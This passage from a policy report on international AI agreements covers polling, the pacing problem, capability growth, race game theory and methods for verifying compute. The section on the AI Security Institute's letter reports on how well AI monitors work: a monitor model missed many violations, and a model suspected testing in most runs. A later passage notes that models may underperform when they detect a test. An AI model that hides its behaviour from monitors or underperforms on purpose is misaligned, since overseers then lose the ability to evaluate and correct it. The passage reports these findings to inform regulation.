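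In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents judged how convincing they found arguments for and against the treaty. The arguments against it included that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties, and that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing. The arguments in favour, which included the risk that the weapons would get out of control, convinced 74% to 81%.

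The Program for Public Consultation then asked whether the United States should actively work for a treaty to ban the development and use of these weapons, with a United Nations agency monitoring and enforcing the ban (*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). In the end, 74% were in favour, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

At least 60% of respondents found the argument about enemies convincing and 74% favoured the treaty, so at least 34% must have done both. These respondents saw the risk that an enemy might cheat and gain an advantage as a drawback of the treaty, but not as a decisive reason to reject it.

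The Maryland survey found almost no party gap, whereas most Republicans in the Fox News survey wanted to act alone. Differences between the surveys could explain this. Fox News asked about coordination in general, while the Maryland researchers described a ban on one frightening kind of weapon, enforced by an agency. The Maryland respondents had also spent time on the arguments, which most voters never will. Their answers are good evidence that Americans can support an enforced treaty after considering the case against it, but weaker evidence of support for voluntary commitments on AI models, which have no enforcement agency.

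Support had fallen from 81% in the group's survey of March 2024. The 7-point drop is probably too large to be due to chance alone if the samples were similar in size, but two surveys cannot show why it happened. Public support has not determined policy. The United States has been developing such weapons since 2023, and Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel have not supported a ban either.

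### Trust in governments and AI companies

Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively, and published the results in *How People Around the World View AI* in October 2025. The international figures in the table are medians, so half of the countries had a higher share and half a lower one.

| Regulator | Trust it (25-country median) | Do not trust it (25-country median) | Americans who trust it | Americans who do not |
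|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

The EU is the most trusted to regulate AI, although American and Chinese companies do most of the advanced development. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trust their own country to regulate it, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In all 25 countries surveyed, people with a favourable view of China are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Some of the answers may therefore reflect general feelings about a country more than judgements of its AI policy.

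Americans are doubtful about their own government too. CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov asked 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 May 2026 whether US government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. The survey had a margin of error of 2.7 points. Of those surveyed, 6% said policy certainly would, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. About eight in ten Democrats were pessimistic, while Republicans were nearly evenly divided.

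The CBS question concerns what people expect from national policy, and pessimists may doubt the government's competence, honesty or willingness to act. In an earlier Fox News poll with a narrower question, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology", according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026).

The public has less trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in them, 29% said not much, and only 3% said a lot. This is a problem for voluntary commitments such as those from Seoul, which leave companies to judge themselves.

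Low trust in companies can be a reason to support an agreement, since people who think companies will hide problems have a good reason to want outside auditors. In one poll, 86% of respondents favoured independent safety standards and 74% had little or no trust in company leaders. Trust matters more when an agreement has no means of checking compliance, or when people also distrust the inspectors.

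### Whether people expect rules to work

The gap between what people want and what they expect is clearest in a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

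According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, yet around half expected companies to develop it "quickly with minimal safeguards". Since the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both views, and the actual overlap is probably larger.

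Most respondents expected advanced AI to be developed. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed in one way or another, while 15% thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually every mental task, the figures were 67% and 23%.

The firm also tested what people knew about current AI. Among those with high scores, 71% thought that expert-level AI should never be built or should wait for proof that it was safe and controllable, compared with 45% of those with low scores. But high scorers were also more likely to expect it to be built (86% to 59%).

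This finding is related to public doubt about international agreements but does not measure it, because the survey did not describe such an agreement. Someone who expected minimal safeguards might have thought that governments would never sign an agreement, that they would sign a weak one, or that companies would break it. These predictions call for different remedies.

America's New Majority Project, which sorts Americans into "New Majority" and "Left Minority" voters, asked a more direct question. It found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted it a great deal. The project's summary gives neither a date nor a sample size, and the question covers only one possible signatory. Naming the Communist Party instead of China may also have lowered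 trust. Pew found that a similar share of Americans, 76%, did not trust China to regulate AI, so many respondents may have been giving their opinion of China.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether the United States, American companies or countries in general would keep an AI agreement. Nearly all the polling evidence on this central doubt is therefore indirect and comes from questions about trust, national policy and the future of the technology.

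Surveys have also done little to separate the four doubts about speed, cheating, open-weight models and criminals. The Quinnipiac poll comes closest, finding that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. This does not show how many share the doubt about criminals, because "humans" could also mean companies, foreign armies or the respondent's own government. It might still suggest that the public would judge an agreement mainly by its effect on misuse, which attackers are already attempting.

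### How wording and sponsors affect the results

Small changes in a question's wording can change a poll's result by more than the margin of error. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* lists two polls with similar questions about regulating AI. In April 2025, 58% of respondents to a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll agreed that the government should "strictly" regulate AI, and 24% neither agreed nor disagreed. In a YouGov and Economist poll of May 2023, 72% wanted the government to regulate AI "heavily" or "somewhat". The second result is higher partly because it includes people who wanted only moderate rules. Opinion may also have changed in the two years between the polls.

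Poll results also depend on how the answers are grouped. Pew and Gallup may have found almost the same opinion on whether it is important for the US to lead in AI, even though Pew's figure is 43% and Gallup's is 79%. Pew's 43% counts only the Americans who consider it extremely or very important. Adding the 34% who said it was somewhat important gives 77%.

Information given during an interview can have a larger effect. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, 66% of respondents initially preferred policies to limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies to allow it. After the interviewers raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50% and support for the fastest possible development rose to 33%. In a section headed "How to use this data", the project says that this threat "can soften support for restrictions". Campaigners can use such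 a result to choose their message, but it also shows that many people's first answer was not firm.

The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the opposite result. Its survey gave respondents descriptions that mentioned benefits as well as risks, which is fairer than listing only dangers. Its published summary is more selective, highlighting support for heavy regulation, for rules like those for medicines and for an immediate pause. The summary omits regulation "like software", presumably a lighter approach, which ranked third overall, ahead of the pause, in the full results from Bryson Gillette. Respondents could support several approaches at once, so at least some of the 73% who supported heavy regulation would not reject something milder.

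Sponsors influence polls mainly through the questions they ask and the results they publicise, and a poll with sound data can still be reported under a biased headline. Universities and research centres also have interests, though usually less direct ones. Pew Research Center gets most of its money from The Pew Charitable Trusts and does not sell AI or campaign for a treaty. Having both sides review the arguments, as the Maryland group does, is a better safeguard than a sponsor's good intentions.

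The samples have weaknesses too. The Maryland group recruited respondents through online panels that people choose to join, and its response rate was 7.9%. Weighting can correct the balance of age, sex or education, but it cannot fully correct for any difference in how people who join panels think about technology. The margin of error doesn't cover such differences either, as the technical notes to the CBS poll state.

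Pollsters have had few real agreements to ask about. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements*, a survey from around 2023, included a hypothetical agreement to limit military AI and noted that governments had not discussed an actual treaty. Support may fall when a real text appears, because a hypothetical treaty doesn't show respondents what their country would give up, who opposes it or which clauses they might dislike.

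A better poll would briefly describe one agreement, such as a promise by the United States and China to let independent experts test models before release. It would ask separately how likely each government and its companies were to keep the promise. A random half of the respondents would first read that inspectors could enter data centres. If that half expected much better compliance than the other, the prospect of inspections would be reducing their doubts. If the two halves gave the same answers, the pessimism would probably have other causes, and better inspections would do little to change it.

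## Speed: why agreements fall behind AI

Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert put the term "pacing problem" in the subtitle of their 2011 essay collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The book gives two causes for the gap. Legislators write many laws as if technology stood still, describing the products that exist at the time. The legislatures, agencies and courts that should update those laws have also become slower. Both problems are worse for treaties, because changing the text usually requires the consent of every government the change will bind.

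David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

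Faster lawmaking would shrink the pacing problem but would not solve the Collingridge dilemma. Even a parliament that could have regulated early cars immediately would have written a law about dust, because the later harms were hard to foresee. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to look hard for signs that they had chosen wrongly, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

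Some of the early ignorance about AI comes from secrecy. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Governments drafting a treaty would want that evidence, and they could require companies to share it confidentially before anyone is harmed.

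### Where the time goes

The first delay comes before diplomats get involved. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took until 1985 to adopt the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but no cuts in CFCs.

Negotiation can then take months or decades. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which did require cuts, nine months after formal talks began in December 1986. They were dealing with one family of chemicals and a few manufacturers. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twelve years, largely because Cold War rivals disagreed about inspections.

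How soon a treaty takes effect depends partly on how many states must ratify it. The chemical weapons treaty needed 65 ratifications. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments wrote after Chernobyl, needed three. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five and still does not have them, so a low threshold does not bring a treaty into force quickly if governments are in no hurry to ratify it.

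| Agreement | Start to final text | Final text to legal force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | 5 months, counted from the accident in April 1986 | 1 month | 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months, from December 1986 | 16 months | 25 months |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 25 months, from April 2022 | Almost 31 months so far | 56 months so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | More than 12 years, from March 1980 | More than 4 years | 17 years |

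Treaties reach companies through national law, which adds delay after they take legal force. The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that applied it to American industry. The treaty also required states to destroy their stockpiles within ten years, with a possible extension of five. The United States finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after the extended deadline.

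These totals can also exaggerate the delay, because governments and companies sometimes act before a treaty takes effect. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before any treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, nine months before the Montreal Protocol took effect. New scientific findings that month also influenced the company, so its decision cannot be attributed entirely to the treaty.

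The Chernobyl convention is the most encouraging case for Burnham's guardrail on reporting incidents quickly, since it required governments to do much the same thing. Governments agreed to it quickly because it demanded little and a disaster had just shown the need. Relying on a disaster to speed up diplomacy is a poor plan if the first disaster could be irreversible.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

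METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers pay professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then give the same tasks to a model and estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time, which they call its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a person needs for the work, and the model is usually several times faster.

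When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, puts the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about six and a half months. The forum post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes that the revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a little over four months.

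On 20 November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months. The AI Security Institute also found that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, according to Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit.

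If a capability doubles every *d* months and governments work on an agreement for *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in that time.

| Time the agreement takes (*T*) | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |

Twelve months is about the time between Burnham's announcement of the Manchester Compact and the summit where he hopes to agree it. Twenty-four months is close to the total time the Montreal Protocol took. Only the ratio of *T* to *d* matters, so halving the speed of development would help as much as halving the negotiating time.

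The formula assumes that *d* stays the same, but it may not. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate covers overall progress at one company, so it does not translate directly into a new value of *d*. But if *d* fell from four months to two halfway through a two-year negotiation, the growth factor would be 512 instead of 64.

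These numbers don't measure danger, which depends on which abilities a model has, who can use them and how well others can defend themselves. A model that can do software tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. A small improvement that lets a model exploit software flaws, rather than only find them, could add more danger than a much larger earlier improvement.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Extrapolating over long periods also gives absurd results. If the doubling time were four months, growth over the 17 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention would exceed a factor of two quadrillion.

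The calculation does show how much models will have changed from the ones negotiators had in mind, which is a serious problem for any agreement that names particular abilities or contains numbers.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

In May, Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, said the speed of the technology relative to governments kept her up at night, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 29 November, the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that the developers' own ability to supervise their systems might also fall behind. The government published the letter the next day.

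The letter is about AI that does AI research. The endpoint of such research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, adds OpenAI's figure that its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents each working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

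These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, acknowledges that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The evidence on supervision is more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor, an automated system flags some 100,000 records of their work, and people look at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. That might be enough if the automated system reliably put the worst cases first. But when the Institute asked GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

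Good behaviour in a pre-release test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere when the model suspects it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in 85% of the Institute's test runs. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors' broader judgement that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want.

Developers also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. ai-monitor concludes that rules which begin at release come too late, since by then the model may have helped build its successor. This is a strong argument against such rules, but not against regulation in general. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

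### Rules that go stale and deadlines that slip

Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them, counted in arithmetic operations. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

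Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, so an equally capable model would fall below the EU's threshold. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and experts disagree about whether a threshold should count the computation this takes.

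A very low threshold creates the opposite problem, because the treaty would cover many harmless models and leave inspectors less time for the few that matter. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model that few people would now call dangerous, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, some 300 times the lowest proposed threshold.

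Most of the proposals therefore provide for revision. One would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year, while other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. The EU and Biden both let officials change the threshold without a new law. Biden's threshold didn't have time to become outdated, because Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Lawmakers can also postpone deadlines. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. Technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and companies lobbied for more time. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus then moved the first date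 to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The first group of duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal, if the dates hold. The EU passed the amendment in about eight months, so it can change its rules quickly when enough governments and companies want the change. The separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier developers, had already begun in August 2025. But the EU has a parliament, a civil service and courts that can enforce its laws, and a treaty organisation with none of these would probably find it harder to keep to a timetable.

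### Agreements that can change

Diplomats have several ways to keep technical rules from going out of date. One is to agree on a framework first and add detailed protocols later, which saves time only if governments go on to add them. The Vienna Convention on ozone had no targets, but it gave governments a place to negotiate, and the Montreal Protocol followed within 30 months. Climate diplomacy was slower. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but Kyoto entered into force only in 2005.

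The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure handles the pacing problem better. At a regular meeting, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries is enough. The decision binds every party about six months after formal notification, with no new ratification. Expert panels review the science at least every four years to inform these decisions.

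At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties adjusted the limits on the original chemicals, and the new limits took effect in about eight months. They also added new chemicals, but this required an ordinary amendment with ratifications, which took about 25 months. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 4 in eight months and about 76 in 25 months.

An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a computing threshold or add a required test. It would help less if developers found a new method that the treaty did not mention, the equivalent of a new chemical. The Montreal parties also agreed on the aim and had instruments that measured the ozone layer directly. Governments are unlikely to accept binding majority decisions on AI unless they trust the measurements behind them.

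The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex that the parties can change more easily than the treaty itself. They first changed the lists after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may examine.

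An AI agreement could copy this division. The main text would state the outcome to prevent, such as releasing a model that gives substantial help with mass killing, and an annex would hold the thresholds and tests. The prohibition would stay current even if the annex became outdated. But with wording this broad, a company could not easily tell in advance whether a particular model breaks the rule.

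Governments could also agree in advance that certain duties begin as soon as a model shows a given ability. For example, if a model could carry out a complex cyberattack on its own, its developer might have to hold back its release until outside experts had checked its safeguards. The duties would apply without new negotiations, however fast the technology moved.

Tests for dangerous abilities are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues explain that rewording a question slightly can change a model's results, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests working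 backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Such a trial would be convincing but slow. A failed test is also less reassuring if the model responds to signs of testing by performing below its ability.

If a developer may keep going during testing unless someone proves the model is dangerous, every month of uncertainty adds to the risk. Some treaty proposals would instead make the developer wait until it has shown that the model is safe, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. Such a rule would also delay useful and harmless models, so Vance's objection to excessive regulation applies most strongly to it.

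States can also shorten the delay from ratification by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade on that basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Together, these methods could cut the time for an update from years to months. They save much less time on the first agreement, which governments still have to negotiate.

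### Whether anyone can say what a treaty would contain

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks and public policy, disagrees with people who think it is too early to start on an AI treaty because nobody can say what it would require. He accepts that the technical details are unclear, but argues that negotiators who share a clear goal work them out as they go and that many treaties have routine ways of updating them. He thinks governments should instead ask whether they face a common danger and whether they could verify and enforce a rule against it.

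Manheim compares the pandemic treaty with nuclear arms control. When governments proposed the pandemic treaty in 2021, they agreed that they needed one but not on what it was for. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines and others wanted stronger health systems or supply chains, and in his judgement the result contains almost no real commitments. With nuclear weapons, there was broad agreement that a nuclear war must not happen. A 1946 American plan to put the weapons under international control failed, but governments later dealt with parts of the problem in separate treaties on testing, proliferation and the size of arsenals. For AI, he proposes a similarly simple goal, that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe.

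Detailed drafts exist, so the strongest version of the complaint is wrong. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds that differ by a factor of 10,000, but negotiators could bargain over a number. They would find it harder to agree on a goal, because Trump dismisses the danger that Manheim wants governments to organise around, and the Chinese essay in Qiushi that warned of that danger did not propose slowing down.

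The nuclear example is also less reassuring about speed. Seventeen years passed between the failed American plan and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and Manheim himself says the world was lucky that the weapons developed slowly. He concludes that talks on AI should start at once, before governments know the details, because waiting leaves less time to work them out.

Some of the preparation can be done without a treaty text. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' request that Anna August mentioned, has 1,386 signatories. It says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and asks the American government to support international work on those tools. One signatory added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

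## Rival developers: the incentive to cheat and the means to check

An agreement reached in time would still fail if its parties did better by breaking it. Game theorists study this problem with simple games in which each player's result depends on both players' choices. Two of these games fit rival AI developers or states, and they give very different reasons for hope.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

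Suppose developers A and B can each hold back a powerful model until it is safe, or race to finish first. Each cell of the table gives invented scores for how good the outcome is for A and then for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A races whatever it expects B to do. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not change these payoffs. Trust does not help either, because a developer gains the most from cheating when it fully trusts its rival to hold back.

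Now suppose that racing by either developer might cause a catastrophe that hurts both. If the catastrophe would cost each developer 100 points and its chance is 3%, each one's expected loss is 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from both developers' scores in every outcome where at least one races produces a different game.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
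| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. If B races, A still prefers to race, since the danger exists anyway and holding back would also lose A the market. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. An agreement can hold here without punishment, as long as each side expects the other to keep it.

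Which game the developers are in depends on what they believe about risk and reward. In this example, a developer gains 2 extra points by racing against a rival that holds back, so the expected loss from a catastrophe has to exceed 2 points to make holding back the better choice. With damage of 100 points, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 2%. But if a developer thought that winning alone was worth 50 points instead of 5, because the winner would dominate the world economy, the chance would have to exceed 47%.

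A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival may count the expected loss only when the rival races, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a related reason for building AI at all, which is that staying out could leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

In the stag hunt, rivals who fear AI more need less trust in each other to reach an agreement. Let *E* be the expected loss and *q* the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. By holding back, A gains *E* − 2 points if B does the same and loses 1 point if B races, so A should hold back if *q* is greater than 1/(*E* − 1). A therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that B will hold back if the expected loss is 3, but only more than 10% confident if it is 11.

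*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for new capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems reasonable, since each company would lose much less by running a shared safety test than by giving up its lead. An agreement on testing could therefore hold with less enforcement than an agreement to slow down.

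People who see little danger may be thinking of a third game, called Deadlock, in which both players prefer a race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) began with payoffs of this kind. In each round, two unsafe players got 2 points each and two safe players got 1 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe rival got 0.6. Unsafe play also added to a player's risk of disaster. Before counting this risk, two safe players could expect about 13% less over a whole race than two unsafe ones, so mutual safety gave the higher expected score once the risk passed roughly 13%. Even then, unsafe play remained more tempting in any single round.

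Trump's view of AI resembles the game of Deadlock. Someone who holds this view would not want an agreement even if everyone kept it, so no inspection scheme would persuade them. A government that fears catastrophe may also race if it thinks its rival does not fear it.

### The chance of detection

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make cheating less attractive. A party that cares only about its own gains keeps the agreement if

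*G* < *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss that follows detection. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the chance must exceed 25%. Halving the gain has the same effect as doubling the loss, and either would bring the necessary chance down to 12.5%.

This version assumes the cheater keeps the gain after detection. If inspectors find the project early enough to stop it, the cheater also loses the gain, and a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter cheating.

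Frequent inspections can make up for a low chance of detecting cheating in each one. Three independent inspections that each have a 10% chance of detecting it have a combined chance of about 27%. But the inspections would not be independent if the cheater worked at a site that nobody had thought to visit, because every inspection would miss the cheating.

If the gain from cheating, *G*, is larger than the loss, *L*, even certain detection does not deter it. A state might expect superintelligence to give it control over its rivals, which would raise *G*, and to leave them unable to punish it, which would lower *L*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, warns that such a state might "dash for the finish line". Other countries with enough chips might then abandon the agreement and race too.

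Two further assumptions are that cheating is detected in time and that somebody will respond. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries may prefer to believe an unconvincing explanation. *p* is the cheater's own estimate of the chance of detection, so a government that overestimates its secrecy may cheat even when inspectors are likely to find out.

### How inspectors could check

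Verification starts with each party declaring its large data centres and the chips in them, so that inspectors can compare the declaration with what they find. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would, for example, cover any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to move these groups into declared sites and register them, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

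The limit on chips is low because a developer with few chips can train for longer. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the draft allows for training a model. Declarations can expose contradictions, such as a site that uses far more electricity than its listed chips need, but they cannot reveal a site that a government leaves out. Satellites and electricity records may help find large undeclared sites, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone.

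Inspectors can also keep records of chips, counting them as they leave the factory and following each one to a declared site. Few factories make these chips. As MIRI explains, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. If a factory ships more chips than the registers show, some are unaccounted for.

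The records are weakest for chips that customers bought before the counting started and for chips that smugglers divert. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that a smuggling network had illegally exported or tried to export. At the price in MIRI's draft, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. Running at less than half their theoretical speed, those chips could reach the draft's training limit within a week.

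Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. At declared sites they could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training a large model needs more traffic than running a finished one. For suspicious undeclared sites, the draft treaty would require the host country to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. In that time the host could delete files but could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed.

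Auditors read a developer's training records and test results, question staff and check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. They can find a dangerous ability in a lawful model, which counting chips cannot do. But they depend on what the developer shows them, and the tests are unreliable.

Whistleblowers may be the best way to discover a secret project, because any such project needs staff who could report it. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy contracts that prevent staff from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections would help less in a country that could arrest whistleblowers before they left. Few people may have the right skills to build such a project, so intelligence agencies might notice if several of them stopped publishing or moved to the same remote town. The treaty's notes cite David Luan, who in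 2025 ran an Amazon AI laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in algorithms, or in training across many sites, could make verification much harder. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, in two years 16 chips could do what takes 128 today. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and less reliable, because ideas are easier to hide.

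No single detection method is sufficient, but a secret project has to evade all of them. It needs unrecorded chips, a site that is not noticed in satellite images and staff who keep quiet. If each of three methods had an independent 15% chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one of them would expose it would be 39%.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it included none of these methods and created no inspection agency. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

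The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it from outside, partly because making vaccines requires much of the same equipment as making weapons.

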